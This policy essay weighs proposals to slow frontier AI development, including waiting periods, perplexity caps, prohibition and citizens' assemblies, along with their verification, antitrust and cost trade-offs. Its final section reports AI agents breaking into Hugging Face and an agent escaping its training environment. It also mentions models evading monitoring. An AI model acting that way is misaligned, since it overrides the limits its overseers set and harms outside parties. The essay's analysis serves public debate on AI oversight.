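Funding is harder to get right. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which used the money to hire reviewers and approve medicines much faster. But the agency negotiates its review targets with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the agency disputed this. A levy on AI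 developers to fund their regulator would be safer if the law fixed the amount and the companies had no say in how quickly the regulator worked.

Even a fixed source of money protects an agency from only some opponents. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and funded it through the central bank, so that legislators under pressure from banks couldn't cut its funding each year. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. The following February, a new acting director appointed by the president declined to request the next payment and told staff to stop most of their work.

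## Could slowing frontier AI development buy more time?

A testing agency or a benefits system has to be ready before it is too late to act on the harm it targets. Slowing the development of the most capable models would give people more time to build these institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. By September he had come to support slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with what models can do.

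### What people have proposed

In late July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they asked for a way to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

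Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. The law would also let the government block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster than people can supervise. Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

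On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the current text, but the same principles would restrain companies if somebody else set the limits and judged the safeguards.

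Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in October 2025 calling for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe and strong public support for building it. The letter soon had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

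The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, are more concerned with who decides. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | How anyone would check | What the time is for |
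|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | The US government, then other countries | With tools that nobody has developed yet | Security, oversight and new risks |
| Amodei's waiting period | Congress | Evaluators inside each company | Letting risk prevention catch up |
| OpenAI's limits | The leading developers | Published perplexity scores, but no named inspector | Better monitoring of models |
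| Prohibition | Every country that could build superintelligence | Probably inspections of large data centres | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Citizens' assembly | Companies and governments, which would have to follow its advice | Independent evaluators | A public decision about the pace |

The waiting period needs the fewest parties to agree, since one legislature could impose it on most of the leading developers. It is also a sensible length for testing a model. But it would be hard to enforce, because a company could keep its new model away from the team designing the next one and still let engineers use it to speed up software that every team relies on. An evaluator would need records of how the model was used across the whole company.

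Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them the same access as its own risk assessors. Landemore and Tang welcome such evaluators but doubt that they could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, as long as the companies appoint them and set the thresholds.

Inspectors could find a very large training run more easily than a small one, because it needs far more chips and electricity. A prohibition would be difficult because the law would have to define a system that doesn't exist yet and forbid the steps towards it early enough to prevent it from being built.

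A citizens' assembly would have legitimacy but no power of its own. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens first met in October 2016 and recommended legalising abortion the following spring. Voters approved the change in May 2018, 19 months after the first meeting. That was in one country whose parliament was willing to hold a referendum, whereas a global assembly would have no parliament to report to.

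### Whether perplexity can measure the speed

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for a common yardstick a week before Altman and Brockman's post. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it has learned to do this. At each step the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

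loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands.

Perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit slightly stricter than GPT-4's score would therefore have done little to restrain OpenAI in those years, while its models learned to reason and to work as agents.

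Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

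Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without harming its abilities. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving the whole passage a probability of e^(−260). One splits the passage into 130 tokens, so its loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. The other splits it into 100 longer tokens, so its loss is 2.6 and its perplexity is 13.5. Inspectors could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens, but scores would still be hard to compare because each company chooses its own training data and test text.

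The third objection worries Kaplan for safety reasons. Companies that couldn't improve the first stage would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would give a better picture and be harder to cheat, but companies would have more to argue about with four measures than with one. A rough limit that everyone interprets the same way may hold up better, as Mengesha's work on thresholds suggests.

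A cap on perplexity might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if companies with no other way to improve their models moved their money into later training.

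### How far one company can slow down alone

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If a company with that lead stopped improving its models, it would lose two thirds of the lead in 60 days and all of it in 90.

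Leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that OpenAI's next internal model has better perplexity than GPT-6.2. If such a model is two months ahead of the public ones, the real lead is five months:

| Lead at the start | After a 14-day wait | After a 60-day wait | After a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days (public models only) | 76 days | 30 days | 0 days |
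| 150 days (with an unreleased model) | 136 days | 90 days | 60 days |

Two 90-day waits would erase even the longer lead. That lead may be shorter than it looks, because the developers of open models also have unreleased models, and other closed developers may be only weeks behind the leader.

The table exaggerates the loss in one way. Under Amodei's plan, researchers could go on working with their old model during the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days costs this many days of progress:

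W × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model would double the speed of AI research, waiting 90 days to use it delays research by 45 days. If it would make research ten times as fast, the same wait delays research by 81 days. Waiting therefore causes the least delay when AI contributes little to AI research, and the most when recursive self-improvement is close, which is when Amodei most wants companies to wait.

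Under a US law, American AI companies would no longer have to fear losing to each other, but they could still fear losing to a Chinese company. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips to give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down, while also cooperating with China on safety. These aims conflict to some extent, because China has little reason to help preserve an American lead. But companies that are behind copy published methods and train on the outputs of leading models, so they would probably slow down too if the leaders did.

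Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no company can afford to brake alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, and each is tempted to leave for a hare. With invented payoffs, the difference looks like this:

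| Your choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, slowing down is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also slow down is above two thirds. If there are five rivals and the effort fails when any one of them races, each must be about 92% likely to slow down. Verification can provide that confidence. Without it, everyone may race even though nobody wants to.

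The game that companies and governments are playing depends on what they believe about the danger. A government that expects superintelligence to be safe and decisive would assign winning a payoff of 5, and inspections could not change that belief. President Trump, who has called talk of a robot takeover a hoax, may see it that way. So verification would help rivals who already fear the same disaster, but governments that don't fear it would first need evidence of the danger.

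### How much time a slowdown would add

Suppose that the window for some harm closes when models are four generations better than today's, and that a generation normally takes six months. The window is then 24 months. If every developer waits before each generation and makes no progress while waiting, it grows as follows:

| Measure | Length of the window |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | 24 months |
| 14-day waits | 26 months |
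| 60-day waits | 32 months |
| 90-day waits | 36 months |
| A cap on perplexity, on Ivanov's central estimate | 46 months |

An agency that takes three years to build would be a year late without a slowdown, and only just ready with 90-day waits. If research continued at half speed during those waits, the window would last 30 months, which is too short for the agency. At the less favourable end of Ivanov's range, a cap on perplexity would give 32 months. The proposals under discussion would therefore make a real difference to measures that need a year or two, but they wouldn't give the world time to negotiate a treaty.

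The extra months also help only if people use them. Testers could spend a 90-day wait looking for dangerous behaviour in a finished model if they had access from the first day, which Britain's institute did not have in September. A legislature that postpones its own work because of a slowdown ends up no better prepared.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would help shape rules that its rivals must follow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. But Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself, which is an argument for public regulation, while Sacks uses a similar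 suspicion to argue against it.

Some limits would protect the leading company's advantage and others would not. Requiring every company to wait 90 days per generation would leave the gaps between them about the same, while requiring them all to stop at the same level of ability would let the followers catch up. A law could also exempt developers whose models are well behind the best, which would spare small companies the cost of evaluators and risk assessments.

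Private agreements to slow down carry the greatest legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk violating US antitrust law, even if they have a good reason, but they can generally lobby together for a law. A statute that imposed the same wait on everyone would avoid the problem. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the limits individually, might also avoid it if the companies really do decide separately.

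Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said safety work needn't wait for one. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who replied opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance could come much sooner than a new law, and companies would at least know which conversations are legally safe.

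### What a delay would cost

Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and slowing down postpones this by three months, about 1.5 million more people would die. Since there are more than 8 billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it loses if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.02 percentage points.

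For someone who thinks such a catastrophe is a serious possibility, a delay easily passes that test, but only if it reduces the danger at all. A three-month delay in which safety researchers learn nothing would lead to the same 1.5 million deaths. That death toll is probably too high, though, because trials and slow adoption would hold up many cures anyway. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, too, postponing a fast-growing benefit by a few years reduces its value only slightly.

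Another worry is that chips will pile up during a pause, so that companies can train far larger models as soon as it ends. If the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, it would grow 1.4-fold during a three-month pause and 64-fold during a three-year ban. This is therefore a weak objection to Amodei's plan but a strong one to a long ban that ends on a single day. Governments could reduce the jump by lifting a ban in stages. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models, though they would still want some to run existing models.

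### Whether developers will actually delay

OpenAI has slowed some of its development this year. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around the same time, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

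OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad test result even when that means losing sales. It is weaker evidence that development slowed, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A company can hold back a product and still use what it learned, and possibly the model itself, to build the next one.

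Anthropic has postponed research as well as a release. After announcing in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law, which gives some idea of how long a company will wait while its competitors are free to continue. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, but one morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

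Governments have already forced longer interruptions. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks this summer to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, according to Fortune (2026). So the US government can hold up a model within weeks under existing law. But those orders restricted who could use the models, and a developer can keep using a model internally while its customers wait.

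Companies choose the length of their voluntary delays and can end them just as easily, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its promise to pause. Its current delay will be easier to judge than most because it has a set date. If the evaluators inside the company can see how it uses its computing power, they will be able to report in January whether it really delayed training.
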